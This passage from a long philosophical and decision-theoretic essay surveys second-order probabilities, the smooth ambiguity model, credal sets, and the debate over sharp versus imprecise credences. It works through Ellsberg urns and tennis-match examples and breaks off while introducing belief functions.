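But resilience is not the same as weight of evidence. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* describes a coin that is equally likely to have a 75 percent or a 25 percent chance of heads. The odds between the two possibilities are 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. After a hundred heads and a hundred tails the odds are even again and the credence in heads is 0.5, and one more head would raise it to 0.625, just as it would have done at the start. Two hundred tosses have made this credence no more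 resilient at all. (A sensible person would by then suspect that the coin was fair, but this second-order distribution gives that possibility no weight.)

The physicist E. T. Jaynes arrived at a similar idea from the logic of propositions. For any claim A, he introduced a proposition A_p, which means roughly that the probability of A is p whatever else one has learned. Formally, P(A | A_p, E) = p for any evidence E. There is one such proposition for each p, and the A_p distribution describes how one's credence is spread over them. Its mean is one's credence in A. The definition can't hold for all evidence, since someone who has seen a coin land heads should no longer give heads a probability of 0.5. In *The Ap distribution*, the blogger criticalpoints therefore interprets p as the credence one would reach after unlimited evidence.

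Some readers of that post replied that this is just the standard statistical treatment of an unknown chance under another name. They are right about the coins, because the A_p distributions are the same two Beta distributions. Another reader thought that Jaynes had found a useful way to compress evidence. The bettor doesn't need to remember the order or number of her 98 tosses, only the two 50s in Beta(50, 50), which she updates when new evidence arrives.

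### Why one bet cannot reveal the extra layer

If a second-order distribution is only another way to write an ordinary probability function, it cannot explain choices that no probability function explains. Savage, who credited the point to Max Woodbury, objected that if someone's probability for an event is itself uncertain, averaging over the possibilities gives a single "composite" probability that does everything the original probability did.

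Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper from the 1980s, sets out the algebra. Let PP(i) be the second-order probability that P_i is the right probability function. The expected value of a bet is

Σ_i PP(i) × Σ_w P_i(w) × U(w),

where w ranges over the outcomes and U(w) is what the bet pays in each. Adding up in the other order gives Σ_w P(w) × U(w), where P(w) is the average of the P_i(w). Only the average matters. A $100 ticket on one toss is worth $50 with either coin, and no second-order distribution over the balls in Ellsberg's urn can produce the usual choices, since the average gives black one definite probability. Kyburg adds that anyone whose credence differed from this average would be open to a series of bets that she was certain to lose.

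A defender of sharp credences can accept all this and point out that people often get to learn something before they bet. Suppose the bettor may watch one toss, then choose a side for the next toss and win $100 if she is right. With the untested coin, she should bet on whatever came up, and she wins two times in three, so watching the first toss raises the value of her bet from $50 to $66.67. With the tested coin, watching adds only about 50 cents. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Credal resilience* notes that information is usually worth more when credences are less resilient. So an agent can use a second-order distribution to decide what to investigate, even when it gives her no reason to prefer one bet over another today.

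When there is nothing more to learn, someone could still justify preferring the tested coin by adjusting expected values for resilience. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this would depart from the orthodox theory as much as adopting sets of probabilities does.

### A model in which the levels do not collapse

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a departure of this kind, now usually called the smooth ambiguity model. The agent has a second-order distribution μ over candidate probability functions π. She works out the expected utility of an option f under each candidate, but before averaging she applies a function φ to each result:

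V(f) = E_μ [ φ( E_π [ u(f) ] ) ].

Here u is her utility for money. Its shape describes her attitude to known risks, and the shape of φ describes her attitude to not knowing the probabilities. If φ is a straight line, she averages as Kyburg does, and the levels of probability reduce to one. If φ is concave, flattening out as values rise, a gain under one candidate doesn't fully make up for an equal loss under another, so she prefers options whose expected value varies less from candidate to candidate.

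To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a bettor facing Ellsberg's three-colour urn gives equal credence to two possibilities: the 60 balls of unknown colour are all yellow, or they are all black. Let u be the amount of money and φ the square root. The last column gives the certain payment she would value as highly as the bet.

| Bet of $100 on | Expected value if no balls are black | Expected value if 60 are black | Average of the square roots | Equivalent certain payment |
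|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | 5.77 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 | 4.08 | $16.67 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $33.33 | 7.89 | $62.20 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | 8.16 | $66.67 |

She makes the usual choices with a definite second-order distribution. She still gives the bet on black some value, whereas the worst-case rule over the same two candidates would make it worthless. Klibanoff and colleagues show that their model approaches the worst-case rule as φ becomes more and more concave. They see the separation of belief from attitude as an advantage. Under the worst-case rule, a wide credal set may reflect poor information or a cautious temperament, and her choices don't show which. In the smooth model, information changes μ and temperament changes φ.

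The bettor in this example has to treat two credences of one half differently. If she knew that a fair coin decided between an all-black and an all-yellow filling, she would value the bet on black at $33.33. When the one half is only her own opinion, she values it at $16.67. Klibanoff and colleagues defend this by comparing a 20 percent guess that a particular expert is the best informed with a 20 percent chance in a lottery. The guess is softer information, and they think a person may reasonably be more careful with it. A strict follower of Savage denies that this difference should affect choices. Raiffa's coin is also a problem for this approach, because the bettor values his two packages equally although she prefers each part of one to the corresponding part of the other.

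The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that the model would also make people averse to two-stage lotteries whose odds they know completely. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that this misdescribes the information. In Epstein's example, a draw from one urn determines how someone fills another. A bettor who knows the contents of the first urn knows the probability of every pair of draws, so only one candidate probability function remains, μ assigns it probability 1, and the model becomes ordinary expected utility. The reply works, but it depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. Each outcome must include the draw that determines the filling as well as the colour of the ball, and a simpler description without that draw would give the result Epstein objected to.

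### The tennis matches again

Under the same assumptions as before, Julie's second-order distribution for match A has all its weight at a chance of 0.5. Her distribution for match B is flat, like the one for the untested coin, and her distribution for match C has half its weight at 0.1 and half at 0.9. Savage mentions a more extreme case than match C, a trick penny that either always falls heads or always falls tails. Someone can be sure that the probability of heads on its first toss is 0.5 without believing that the penny is fair.

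| Match | Mean | Variance | Value of a $10 ticket, ordinary expected value | Value of a $10 ticket, smooth model with square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.083 | $5.00 | $4.44 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.16 | $5.00 | $4.00 |

Unlike the orthodox theory, the smooth model gives Julie a reason to prefer match A, but it also makes match C the least attractive. The friend's tip that turned match B into a match of type C would give her more evidence, yet it would lower what she would pay for the ticket by 44 cents. The model penalises disagreement among the candidates, which is not what Keynes meant by a lack of weight. Rewarding Julie for having more evidence will require a different adjustment.

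### The regress

If the bettor is unsure whether the chance of heads is 0.5, she may also be unsure whether Beta(1, 1) is the right distribution over chances. Savage thought second-order probabilities would lead to "an endless hierarchy" of higher orders, which would be hard to interpret and make the theory less realistic. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why the probability of a distribution should be certain when the distribution itself is not. A small error in the second-order probabilities can change a decision, just as one in the first-order probabilities can.

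This objection is much weaker because the averaging that made second-order distributions look useless in a single bet also collapses higher orders. Suppose the bettor has mixed up her coins and picks one at random. She now has a third-order distribution, with one half on Beta(1, 1) and one half on Beta(50, 50). For predicting tosses, this is the same as a single second-order distribution that averages the two. Her probability of two heads is the average of 1/3 and 0.2525, or about 0.293, and after one head, her probability that the next toss is heads is about 0.586. A fourth or fifth level would collapse in the same way. Kyburg concludes that one joint distribution can always replace the higher orders, and *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) likewise describes them as ordinary conditional expectations that follow from the original model. Statisticians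 commonly use models with several such layers despite Savage's warning.

The hierarchy needn't be endless, because the bettor can stop at any level and combine everything below it into one probability function. But combining the levels doesn't show that the probabilities at the top were right. It can also change the choices of someone who follows the smooth model, because φ treats the levels differently and she has to say where the boundary between them lies.

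### When there is no chance to be unsure about

For a coin or a die, a second-order distribution has a fairly clear meaning. In Kyburg's example of a die that may be loaded, each candidate probability function corresponds to a loading and the long-run frequencies it would produce. Many questions involve nothing comparable. Whether an obscure chemist was born on an odd-numbered day is already settled, so the physical chance that he was, if there is one, is either 0 or 1. A second-order distribution over that chance would have a spike at 0, with height equal to the credence in an even day, and a spike at 1, with height equal to the credence in an odd day. The distribution would be the same for someone who had spent a week in the archives and someone who had never heard of the chemist, as long as they had the same credence.

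*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, builds on a suggestion of de Finetti's for handling such cases. On this view, being unsure about a probability means being aware of reasonably likely possibilities, which Pearl calls contingencies, that would change the probability if they were true. Suppose a disreputable gambler made a coin in a basement. We might think there is an 80 percent chance that the coin is fair, a 10 percent chance that its probability of heads is 0.6, and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.4. The probability of heads then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.002. Both figures come from an ordinary model of what affects the coin, and the same approach works for an election or a diagnosis, even though neither can be physically loaded as a coin can.

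It is hard to decide which contingencies to count. De Finetti had already noticed that someone who picks them cleverly can produce almost any spread around the same credence. If a bell will ring if and only if a normal coin lands heads, learning whether it rang would move the probability of heads to 0 or 1, but that is no reason to be less confident in the 0.5. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event and counts its direct causes, along with the causes of whatever has been observed. Even then, a full description of the toss, including the coin's speed and spin, would make the result nearly certain. Pearl leaves out such details because nobody expects to learn them in ordinary life.

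Confidence in a probability should depend on how the probability would change given further facts, including facts we don't expect to learn. Pearl considers a specialist who puts a patient's chance of stomach cancer at 10 percent before asking any questions. If the patient refuses to answer any, the specialist knows that no answers will change the figure, but shouldn't be any more confident in it, because the belief still depends on the same unknown facts about the patient.

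Contingencies give second-order distributions a meaning without physical chances, but the distributions are then relative to a list of contingencies. The smooth model needs more than this, because its axioms cover bets on which candidate probability function is right, and nobody could settle such a bet about the chemist's birthday. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a model can be useful even if we can't test some of its implications, and that we can still test the smooth model's predictions about ordinary bets.

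### Where the weights come from

As with match B, the flat distribution for the untested coin is only one of many symmetric distributions that give heads a probability of 0.5. With Beta(1/2, 1/2), which has more weight near 0 and 1, one head would raise the credence to 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the flat distribution. With Beta(10, 10), it would raise it to only 0.52. So even if the bettor has avoided an arbitrary number for one toss, the choice of how fast to learn may still be arbitrary.

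Symmetry doesn't settle which probabilities to assign. Savage discusses an urn containing two balls, each white or black. If the three possible contents (two white, two black, one of each) are equally likely, the probability of a mixed urn is 1/3. If instead each ball is separately as likely to be white as black, it is 1/2. Both assumptions give a probability of 1/2 that the first ball drawn is white. But if that ball is white and is put back, the probability that the next draw is white is 5/6 on the first assumption and 3/4 on the second. Savage declined to choose between the assumptions, and took the conflict as a sign that we can't neatly divide what a person knows from what she knows nothing about.

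Defenders of second-order distributions reply that evidence soon makes the choice of starting distribution unimportant. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1/2, 1/2) both lead to a credence in heads of about 0.6. This is a good answer when data are plentiful and the starting distribution was fairly spread out. Someone who started from Beta(50, 50) would still be at 0.55. The reply helps much less with an untested coin or an event that happens only once, which are the cases where people wanted to represent ignorance.

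An agent who can list the candidate probabilities but has no grounds for weighting them could keep them as an unweighted set, called a credal set. In a footnote, Savage called this a "tempting" way to represent opinions that a person feels unsure about. According to Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, a second-order distribution describes how plausible each candidate is, while a credal set describes which candidates remain admissible.

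## Intervals and sets of probabilities

The credal set for Ellsberg's three-colour urn contains every probability function that the bettor's evidence does not rule out, one for each probability of black from 0 to 2/3. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. An event's upper probability is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. The lower probability of "red or yellow" is 1/3, so the upper probability of black is 2/3.

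The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have complete and precise opinions. The agent believes whatever all the members believe. In the urn case, they agree that "black or yellow" is more probable than red. They disagree about whether black is more probable than red, so the agent has no view on that.

An agent can need a set of probabilities even when she has a sharp credence in every simple event. Suppose she gives rain in Lisbon tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and rain in Oslo 0.6, and she has no idea whether the weather in the two cities is connected. The probability of rain in both can't exceed 0.6, and it can't be below 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and the probability of rain in at least one city can't exceed 1. A single probability function must assign rain in both cities one number from 0.3 to 0.6, and any number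 she picks implies something about how rain in one city is related to rain in the other.

### Buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* explained lower and upper probabilities in terms of bets. For a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, the lower probability is the highest price an agent would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price she would sell it for.

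De Finetti had allowed only one price. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, he assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a ticket at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. If her prices also avoid certain inconsistencies, they form a probability function. C. A. B. Smith questioned the assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory without it. A bettor who takes the full range for the urn would pay nothing for a $100 ticket on black and would not sell one for less than $66.67. At any price in between, she would neither buy nor sell. Someone who maximises expected value with a sharp credence can't decline both, because at every price at least one side of the bet has an expected value of zero or more. Supporters of credal sets regard the gap between the prices as a way to suspend judgement.

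Walley set three conditions on the prices. The agent should always be willing to pay up to a ticket's smallest possible payout. If every payout doubles, her price should double. She should pay at least as much for two tickets together as the sum of her prices for each. She may pay more for the pair, as in the urn example, where she would pay $0 for a ticket on black and $0 for a ticket on yellow, but $66.67 for both, because together they pay $100 unless the ball is red.

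Buying prices meet these conditions exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability functions. So anyone who accepts the conditions must price tickets as if she had a credal set, just as anyone who accepts de Finetti's stricter conditions must price them as if she had a single probability function. De Finetti's prices determine that function uniquely, but different credal sets can lead to the same buying prices.

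### What an interval leaves out

Replacing the set of probabilities with a list of intervals, one for each event, loses information. Suppose three pundits on the radio and three on television each give probabilities for the result of a football match. A ticket on the match pays $10 for a home win, $5 for a draw and nothing for an away win.

| Pundit | Home win | Draw | Away win | Expected value of the ticket |
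|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | $6.50 |
| Radio 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $4.50 |
| Radio 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | $4.00 |
| Television 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | $6.00 |
| Television 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $5.50 |
| Television 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $3.50 |

On both panels, the probability of each result runs from 0.2 to 0.5, and the probability of any two results together runs from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who recorded only these intervals could not tell the panels apart. But a listener who adopts the radio panel's opinions as her credal set would pay up to $4.00 for the ticket, while a viewer who adopts the television panel's would pay up to $3.50.

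Intervals also leave out some comparisons between claims. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, notes that an agent can have the same interval for two claims and still be more confident of one. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of heads on the next toss covers that whole range, and so does the probability of heads on both of the next two tosses. But every probability function in the set makes heads on the next toss more probable than heads on both.

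### Sets for the three tennis matches

Julie can use credal sets for her tennis matches. Matches A and B are as before. For match C, suppose she knows only that the stronger player wins at least nine times in ten, so Anna's chance is either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

| | Match A | Match B | Match C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for Anna winning | exactly 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Convex set for Anna winning | exactly 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
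| Arbitrary set for Anna winning | exactly 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1, or 0.9 to 1 |
| Interval for each player winning one of two meetings | exactly 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.18 |

All three representations separate match A from the others. To separate B from C on one match, Julie needs a set with a gap in the middle. A convex set can't have a gap because it contains every weighted average of its members, so if it contains 0.1 and 0.9, it also contains 0.5.

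If she also considers a second meeting, intervals are enough to distinguish the two matches. The probability that each player wins once is 2θ(1 − θ), where θ is Anna's chance of winning each time. This probability can reach 0.5 in match B but never exceeds 0.18 in match C, and averaging its possible values cannot raise that maximum.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced the term "credal set", thought that such sets should be convex, meaning that they include every weighted average of their members. One objection is that an average can fail to preserve an opinion that all the members share. Suppose one forecaster gives rain in Lisbon and rain in Oslo a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both think the two are unrelated. The equal-weight average of their probability functions gives rain in each city 1/2, but it gives rain in both cities 5/18, rather than the 1/4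 it would have if the two were unrelated. On the averaged opinion, rain in Lisbon is evidence of rain in Oslo, which neither forecaster believes.

None of these representations measures the weight of evidence directly. Walley tentatively suggested the width of the interval as a measure, but the tip that turns match B into a match of type C adds evidence and leaves the width at 1. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives a case where the interval narrows and then widens. An urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue, so the probability of blue lies between 0 and 0.7. A trustworthy friend says that between 30 and 60 balls are blue, which narrows the range to 0.3 to 0.6. Then an even more trustworthy friend says that the first was lying, and the range widens again to about where it began. The agent has heard more at each step, but the width reflects how specific her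 evidence is, and more evidence can make it less specific. In some cases, known as dilation, the range widens whatever the agent learns.

### Evidence that supports no particular number

A range can mean that the agent has a sharp credence she cannot state exactly, as someone with an imprecise scale cannot state the exact mass of a marble, or that the credence itself has no exact value. Lyon compares the second kind of credence to a cloud, which has no exact edge, so even perfect instruments could not measure it exactly. Only the second kind of range can justify the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem, because no single probability function fits them, even one the agent cannot state.

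Many philosophers think that some evidence makes the second kind of range compulsory, even for a perfect reasoner. The best-known defender of this view is James M. Joyce. His argument has roughly this form:

1. An agent's credence should be no more specific than her evidence.
2. Some evidence is so thin or so mixed that it favours no exact number over its neighbours.
3. A sharp credence is more specific than evidence of that kind.
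4. So an agent with such evidence should not have a sharp credence. Her credal set should include every probability function that fits the evidence.

For the claim about thin evidence, philosophers often borrow an example from Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? It is hard to see what could make 0.44 a better answer than 0.21 or 0.78. (Elga himself concludes that credences should be sharp, because he thinks that agents without them can turn down a guaranteed profit.)

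Joyce argues for the claim about specificity with the example of a coin from a factory that can make coins with any bias. An agent who treats every chance of heads as equally likely must also regard every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. Her probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die, so she ought to prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to the same bet on the die. Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to call the bet on the die a mistake.

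The argument depends mostly on the premise that credence and evidence should match in specificity, which has received little independent defence. Lyon finds the premise very plausible but knows of no arguments for or against it. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson support a similar idea with the example of a digital clock that reads 4:03. Someone with no other information should not believe that the time is 4:03 and 36 seconds. The comparison is persuasive if a credence of 0.5 is a belief about the coin in the way that "4:03 and 36 seconds" is a belief about the time, but defenders of sharp credences deny this.

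### The cube factory

The principle of indifference, an old rule, seems to show that even thin evidence supports an exact probability. Under this principle, an agent with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal probability. If she knows nothing about a coin, she should give heads a probability of 0.5.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to the principle of indifference with the example of a factory that produces cubes. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* gives a version in which the sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long and nothing else is known about the cubes. If all lengths in that range are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. But a cube with a 1-centimetre side has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and the volumes range from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, so if all volumes are equally likely,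 the probability is 1/8. The principle gives no reason to prefer lengths to volumes.

Using the area of a face would give 1/4. In general, treating all values of the side raised to the power k as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2^k, so changing k can produce any number strictly between 0 and 1. Van Fraassen regards it as settled that the principle of indifference does not assign unique probabilities.

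The problem also arises in practice. Climate models use the time that ice stays in a cloud, but they could equally use the speed at which it falls. One is the inverse of the other, so a flat distribution over times is not flat over speeds. No single probability function can be neutral about both, but the set of all probability functions over the possible values can, because describing the quantity as a speed instead of a time does not change the set.

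Defenders of the principle can reply that heads and tails are a more natural pair of alternatives than lengths and volumes, so 0.5 may still be right for the coin. Some argue that our choice of terms already reflects evidence, and that if a factory sets its machines by length, we have a reason to describe the cubes by length. Others give up the principle and let an agent hold any credence consistent with her evidence. On this view, the evidence need not single out one number, but the agent's credence is still sharp.

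### Sharp credences about what the evidence supports

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, accepts that some evidence is unclear but argues that sharp credences can deal with it. On her proposal, an agent faced with the jellyfish has a sharp credence that the next object will be toothpaste. Because the evidence is unclear, the agent should also have ordinary uncertainty about which credence it supports, with credences spread over the possible answers.

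This proposal directly answers Joyce's coin example. Carr's agent can say that she doesn't know whether her evidence justifies a probability of exactly 17/101, so she is also unsure whether betting on the die would be a mistake. The proposal also lets a second-order distribution apply when there is no physical chance to be unsure about, as with the obscure chemist's birthday. Someone who has never heard of him can spread her credence over different hypotheses about what her evidence supports.

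Carr also rejects the comparison with the clock. Someone holding a coin of unknown bias can have a credence of 0.5 in heads, and should still be confident that the chance of heads is not 0.5. The exact number describes the person's state of mind rather than the coin, much as an exact blood pressure describes the person's body. If a critic complains that the credence is too informative, Carr asks what it is informative about, and why the agent can't suspend judgement about that.

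Carr argues that it may be indeterminate which sharp credence the evidence requires without the evidence requiring an indeterminate credence. The analogy is a promise. A man offers a lecturer £100 to wear neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer turns up in trousers of a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether the man owes the money, but it does not follow that he must pay in some indeterminate way, perhaps by hiding £100 near the lecturer.

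Carr's proposal represents what the agent doesn't know at least as well as a credal set does, and it also records how seriously she takes each candidate, which an unweighted set does not. But it does not determine which credence she should have about the toothpaste, and Carr thinks it should not, since the agent is supposed to be unsure about that. A defender of credal sets can fairly say that the original complaint remains, because the agent still has one number that she has no reason to prefer to its neighbours. The proposal also does not change how the agent bets. On the simplest version, which Carr considers the most conservative, she bets according to her credence in the event and ignores her doubts about whether that credence is rational, so she has no reason to make the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's problem.

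### Where the range ends

Carr's best argument against credal sets is that evidence too vague to justify a single probability is also too vague to justify the two endpoints of a range. If a defender of sets recommends a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the toothpaste, the evidence gives no reason to prefer it to 0.2 to 0.80001.

The defender of ranges could say that several ranges are acceptable, but a defender of sharp credences could equally say that several numbers are. The defender of ranges could instead insist on the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the agent doesn't know the objective chances. Almost all our uncertain opinions would then span that full range, since we hardly ever know the exact chance of anything. Or she could blur the edges of the set by giving more weight to functions in the middle than to those near the ends. Carr replies that these weights are just the agent's credences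 about which functions her evidence supports, so the defender has adopted Carr's own view.

Rinard argues that the full range is wrong, even though it has no endpoints to choose and fits the cube factory, where varying the description produces every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose one urn contains only green marbles, and you know nothing about the contents of a second urn. You should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second. On the standard reading of credal sets, every function in your set must then give green a higher probability for the first urn than for the second. The probability for the first urn is 1, so no function may assign 1 to green for the second, and the range can't include its upper endpoint.

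Leaving out the endpoints doesn't help. Rinard adds an urn with a million marbles, all green except one. The probability of drawing green from this urn is 0.999999, and you should still be more confident of it than of drawing green from the mystery urn. The set therefore can't include any function that gives green from the mystery urn a probability of 0.999999 or more.

The example by itself removes only a millionth of the range, but it refutes the slogan "no evidence, no constraints". Knowing nothing about the mystery urn is a reason to be far from certain, and this excludes some probability functions. Someone then has to choose the endpoints of the range, because the one range that seemed to avoid arbitrary endpoints is no longer available. Rinard also objects that an agent who starts with the full range can never learn in certain cases.

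Rinard thinks sharp credences suffer from the same false precision, so she doesn't return to them. She argues that no number is the lowest to count as a borderline credence, just as no shade is the first to count as borderline red. She therefore suggests that a range should make a weaker claim. Saying that someone's credence lies between 0.00001 and 0.99999 would mean that no number outside the range is her credence, but would imply nothing about the numbers inside. The slightly narrower range from 0.000011 to 0.99998 could then also be accurate, and a little more specific. Rinard suspects that no formal description of a belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

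Lyon reaches a similar position by treating credal sets as models. Our credences are often vague, and perhaps they ought to be, so a set with exact edges models them imperfectly. On this view, exact edges are an acceptable simplification, like the line a map draws for a coast. Lyon recommends using a single number and a range together, and presents evidence that asking people for both can make their pooled forecasts more accurate.

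This is a good answer to the objection about endpoints, but a defender of sharp credences can use it too. If a range can be a useful but imperfect model of a vague credence, so can a single number. The choice then depends on what each model distorts. A single number distorts almost nothing for match A. For match B, it suggests a settled opinion that Julie doesn't have, which is a much larger error than ending a range at 0.99 rather than 0.98.

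### One more eyewitness

Another argument for credal sets starts from cases where the evidence does not settle which of two hypotheses is more likely. *Chilling out on epistemic rationality* (Schoenfield 2012) describes a detective who is certain that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 accuse Smith, and the gun is his. But Smith has an alibi, the footprints are Jones's, and a lie detector that is right 71 percent of the time points to Jones. The detective is not more confident in either man's guilt than in the other's.

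Then she learns that 69 eyewitnesses accuse Smith, not 68 as she had thought. That is slightly more evidence against Smith, yet it seems reasonable for her to remain undecided. She would have been undecided if she had heard 69 from the start, and the order in which evidence arrives should not matter.

Sharp credences don't allow this. If her credences in the two suspects' guilt are single numbers and neither is greater than the other, both are 0.5. Even slight evidence against Smith must then raise her credence in his guilt above 0.5. That seems wrong for the detective, although it is the right response for a coin she knows to be fair, where any sign of a bias towards heads should make her favour heads.

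A credal set can represent her attitude. Suppose the functions in her set assign Smith's guilt probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and the extra witness multiplies the odds of his guilt by 1.1 on each function. The range moves to about 0.32 to 0.72. Every function now assigns his guilt a higher probability, so she has responded to the evidence, but some are still below 0.5 and others above it. If she had started with a sharp credence of 0.5, she would have moved to 0.524 and favoured Smith as the suspect.

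The same test separates indecision from indifference in choices. Someone indifferent between two bets will take whichever one improves by a dollar, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to after the improvement. So the two attitudes can lead to different behaviour, which some economists deny.

One reply to the argument is that the detective has a sharp credence she can't detect. With so much evidence to combine, her credence might be 0.47 or 0.56 without her knowing it, and one more witness would not move it across 0.5. She would then be mistaken, though understandably, in reporting that she is no more confident in one suspect than in the other.

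Schoenfield herself raises a deeper problem. Suppose a fair coin decided which suspect went into cell 1, and the detective won't learn the result until tomorrow. Because of the coin, every function in the detective's set gives the prisoner in cell 1 a 0.5 probability of being guilty. A new witness then looks into both cells and says that the person in cell 1 did it. If this testimony is as strong as the extra witness's, every function now gives 0.524, so the detective should be slightly more confident that he is the criminal. Tomorrow she will learn whether he is Smith or Jones. Either way, her range for his guilt will then be about 0.32 to 0.72, and she will be undecided again. She already knows that she will have this better-informed attitude tomorrow, so it seems she should adopt it now.

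Schoenfield holds that evidence always supports sharp credences, but that people with limited powers of reasoning need not have them. The detective does nothing wrong by staying undecided, although an ideal reasoner with the same file would reach an exact number. This conclusion is much weaker than Joyce's, because the range reflects the detective's limits rather than those of her evidence. In a later paper, *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield argues that anyone who cares only about accuracy must deny that imprecise credences are ever required.

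### The chance of rain to eight decimal places

Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, thinks that ordinary judgement already favours Joyce's side. If a friend put the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, most people would find that silly. Clifton imagines the friend defending the decimals with the usual arguments for sharp credences, such as that people without them may accept a series of bets that loses overall, or that to stop adding digits is "just giving up". Clifton concludes that if these arguments don't persuade us about the eighth decimal place, they don't rule out imprecision in principle. The remaining question is how imprecise a credence should be in a given case.

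Van Fraassen gives a similar example. Rain may seem more likely to him than not, but does it seem more than π times as likely as not? He doubts that the question has an answer.

Readers of Clifton's post made two good objections. One reader pointed out that 0.5 is as much a single number as 0.50496847. The long figure sounds silly because listeners take the extra digits to mean the estimate is very stable, and because hardly any decision depends on them. A friend with a sharp credence could avoid the misunderstanding by rounding. On this account, the example shows how people should report a credence but doesn't settle whether the credence is sharp.

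The other reader said that exact credences are a standard for ideal reasoners, which the rest of us can only approximate. Defenders of exact credences usually think that we lack them because we can't calculate or introspect well enough. Joyce, Levi and Walley think that even a reasoner without those limits would lack them if her evidence were poor. The example of the friend's eight decimals can't settle this disagreement, because no actual friend is a perfect reasoner.

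Clifton also wants the example to make readers more willing to accept severe imprecision about how our actions affect welfare across the cosmos. That requires a further argument, because someone who finds 0.50496847 absurdly precise may accept a range from 0.45 to 0.55 instead, and still assign a probability of at least 0.9 to a particular charity doing more good than harm.

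## Belief functions and possibility measures

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Random-Set Neural Networks* that evidence can support a group without supporting any member of it. They use the case of a detective with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness says the murderer was a man, but there is a 20 percent chance that the witness was drunk. The testimony gives 80 percent support to "Peter or John" but no basis for dividing that support between them. A probability function has to divide it anyway, while a belief function assigns the whole 80 percent to the pair.

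Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions in his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, building on the statistician Arthur Dempster's work from the 1960s.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m gives each set of outcomes a weight of zero or more. The weights add up to 1, and the empty set gets 0. In the murder case, {Peter, John} has mass 0.8. The other 0.2 goes to the set of all three suspects, because a drunk witness's testimony doesn't rule anyone out.

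Every event then has two numbers:

Bel(A) = the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside A

Pl(A) = the total mass of the sets that share at least one outcome with A

The belief in A, Bel(A), measures the evidence that implies A. The plausibility of A, Pl(A), measures the evidence compatible with A and equals 1 − Bel(not A).

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, a, b and c, with mass 0.6 on {a} and 0.4 on {a, b, c}:

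| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.4 |
| c | 0 | 0.4 |
| a or b | 0.6 | 1 |
| b or c | 0 | 0.4 |

So a has a range of 0.6 to 1, and b has a range of 0 to 0.4. The plausibility of "b or c" is 0.4, not 0.8, because the same 0.4 of mass counts toward the plausibility of each outcome.

Denœux (2020) explains masses by comparing them to a message whose meaning depends on chance. The chance of each meaning is known, but each meaning only narrows the answer to a set. Ellsberg's three-colour urn has this structure. A drawn ball has a 1/3 chance of being red and a 2/3 chance of being black or yellow, so the masses are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The probability of black then ranges from 0 to 2/3, as it did with a credal set.

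### Which credal sets are belief functions

Every belief function has a matching credal set, which contains every probability function P with P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A. Dividing each mass in any way among the outcomes it covers gives a member of this set. In the example, the mass of 0.6 stays on a, and the other 0.4 can be divided among a, b and c in any proportions.

The reverse fails, because some credal sets match no belief function. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* gives the condition that a belief function must meet. For two events it is

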